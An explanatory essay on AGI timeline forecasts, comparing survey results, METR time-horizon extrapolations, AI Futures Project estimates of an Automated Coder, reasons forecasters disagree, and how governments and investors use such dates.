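AI Impacts published the latest survey in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024. It invited 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading venues, and analysed 1,580 responses. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at these venues.

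### From a 16-hour task to a working year

Forecasters can also skip the survey and extend the trend in METR's 50% time horizons. If the horizon keeps doubling at a fixed rate, the wait is:

wait = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ current horizon)

Claude Mythos Preview's horizon of at least 16 hours, from May 2026, is a convenient starting point. A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000. The table uses METR's doubling time since 2024, 89 days, and a slower one of 207 days, close to the seven months in METR's original study:

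| Target | Doublings needed | Wait at 89 days each | Wait at 207 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 3.4 | 10 months (March 2027) | 23 months (April 2028) |
| One working year | 7.0 | 20 months (January 2028) | 47 months (April 2030) |

The report that models could finish week-long (40-hour) tasks by November 2026 fits the faster rate better. Going from 16 hours to 40 takes 1.3 doublings, or about four months if each doubling takes 89 days and nine months if each takes 207. But this is a weak check because METR's tasks had changed in the meantime. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

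Either target counts as AGI only if several assumptions hold, the first being that succeeding half the time is enough. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes. Starting from that figure instead of the 50% horizon adds 2.4 doublings, which delays every date in the table by about 7 months at the faster rate and about 16 months at the slower one.

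For the forecast to hold, software also has to be representative of other work. METR found in 2025 that time horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. If that gap persisted, such work would be five to seven doublings behind, adding 16 to 19 months at the faster rate or three to almost four years at the slower one. Physical work could take even longer.

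The extrapolation also assumes that performance on clean, automatically scored tasks predicts performance on messy ones, and that long tasks differ from short ones mainly in length. Someone who spends a year at a company learns whom to trust, changes the plan after a bad quarter and remembers why. A system could complete a well-specified 2,000-hour programming project without being able to do any of this.

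The AI Futures Project had to make a similar judgement about how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs. In April 2026, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The lower threshold requires 1.6 fewer doublings, which takes about six months off the forecast at the four-month doubling time he uses. His median became roughly a year and a half earlier in the same update, so the lower threshold may account for a good part of the change. In its next update, the AI Futures Project said it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and gave more weight to other methods.

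In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers evaluate AI results on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government list of occupations. In the second quarter of 2024, models succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take people an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, they succeeded on more than 70%. If the trend continues, their success rate on most text-based tasks will be 88% to 97% by 2030. But success here means work of minimally sufficient quality, a much lower standard than the 90th percentile, so both this forecast for 2030 and the institute's for 2050 could turn out to be right.

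### What forecasters disagree about when the question is the same

Forecasters would still disagree somewhat even if they all used the same definition. Members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel all answer identically worded questions. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the total variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

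Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, his colleague at the AI Futures Project, forecast the same milestone with the same computer model and most of the same data, but their median dates in April 2026 were two years apart. The AI Futures Project says that, apart from the model's settings, the biggest difference between them is a matter of "vibes". To Kokotajlo, progress in coding agents feels as if it is leading to an Automated Coder in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland expects one to take longer.

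The project's newer method depends heavily on quantities that nobody has measured well. It starts from coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes the software engineers at AI companies. It assumes that uplift minus 1, the part due to AI, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates in mid-2026 were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. On those estimates, the part due to AI would have to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

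But estimates of the current uplift vary greatly. Anthropic's staff estimate their own at about 4 on average, which would cut the wait to 13 months. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, a figure from a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible value, and starting from that value would lengthen the wait to 44 months. All three cases use the same definition of an Automated Coder. Better measurements of how fast engineers work would narrow this disagreement.

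Another dispute is over whether AI will speed up its own development. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that in November 2026, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, and that OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. Progress could still be slow if experiments need scarce computing power or if people have to choose which results to pursue. If AI doubled the pace of progress, the 47-month wait in the table would fall to under 24 months. The recent trend behind the 89-day doubling time may already include some of this speed-up, so applying it to a forecast that uses that figure could count part of it twice.

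In a 2025 pilot survey summarised in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters (generalists with excellent forecasting records) about such an acceleration. The experts gave a median probability of 20% that six years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace would soon fit into two, while the superforecasters gave 8%. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% for a scenario in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. So these forecasters did not expect a threefold acceleration even if AI reached the working-month target in research itself. The survey had only 18 participants, so the exact percentages mean little.

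Forecasters also disagree about obstacles outside the laboratory. HotNews' *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) quotes Malcolm Murray, a co-author of the safety report, who expects "enormous inertia" in the real world to delay complete social change. Such inertia matters more for a forecast about paid work than for one about passing tests, so its effect on the forecast date depends on the measure chosen.

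Kokotajlo's dates have moved in both directions. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* reported that at the end of 2025 he said progress had been somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* and gave a date of "around 2030". In April 2026 he moved his median earlier, and that summer he moved it slightly earlier again. In November, after METR's study of Anthropic, the AI Futures Project published another update. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, welcomed the shift toward earlier dates but disagreed with the project about 2027, putting the chance that AI will fully automate AI research that year below 50%.

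Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, also changed his AGI forecast in October 2026, to 2028–29. He had previously given about even odds of AGI by 2030. He has long defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities people have. If he still uses that definition, his new date reflects a more optimistic view of AI progress, not an easier standard. The change is a year or two, far smaller than the gap between the forecasts for the two AI Impacts questions.

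### Underestimated benchmarks and late AGI dates

Experts have repeatedly underestimated how much progress AI systems would make on benchmarks. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that, in predictions it collected in 2022, superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and experts in the field 8.6%.

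In the institute's spring 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that the longest 80% time horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. The median expert also expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. That is only 1.4 doublings from Mythos Preview's result, which would take four months at the faster rate and nine at the slower. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

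The same experts put AGI at 2050. They can be wrong about how quickly models will master software tasks and still be right that those tasks reveal little about nursing administration or film editing. METR found in November that models were still poor at designing useful tests and judging arguments, which gives this position some support. But the experts have underestimated progress several times, and they may be making the same mistake about abilities that are harder to measure. Their 2050 date can't be checked for decades, but they could make their position easier to check by naming abilities they expect AI to lack in, say, 2030.

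### How governments and investors use the dates

HotNews reports that US Vice President JD Vance referred to the AGI forecast scenario *AI 2027* in a May 2025 interview about AI competition with China. The AI Futures Project has since clarified that its forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention to slow it. The scenario's dates are therefore not predictions of what will happen regardless of policy, which matters to any official using them to decide whether to slow AI development.

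The median forecast is often the wrong date for a government to plan around. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, assuming it arrives before 2100. Without that assumption, the chance is about 20%, which is enough to justify starting a ten-year reform even though the median date is 2050. A government worried about mass unemployment also needs a different milestone from one worried about AI-assisted hacking, which could become dangerous long before any system can do every desk job. Forecasters can instead predict consequences directly, as *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) does for different levels of AI progress.

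There is less public evidence of how investors use AGI dates. A company deciding whether to build a data centre mainly needs to know how much computing power customers will buy. Demand could rise sharply without AGI. One of the AI Futures Project's methods works in the other direction, from the leading AI company's revenue to a date for the Automated Coder.

The agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft shows how much money can depend on the choice of forecast. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models run out in 2032. On Hassabis's dates, Microsoft would have about three years of access to AGI before then. If the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are right, the rights will probably expire long before AGI exists. An investor would have to check whether the independent panel that verifies AGI will use a definition like Hassabis's or the institute's before relying on either forecast.
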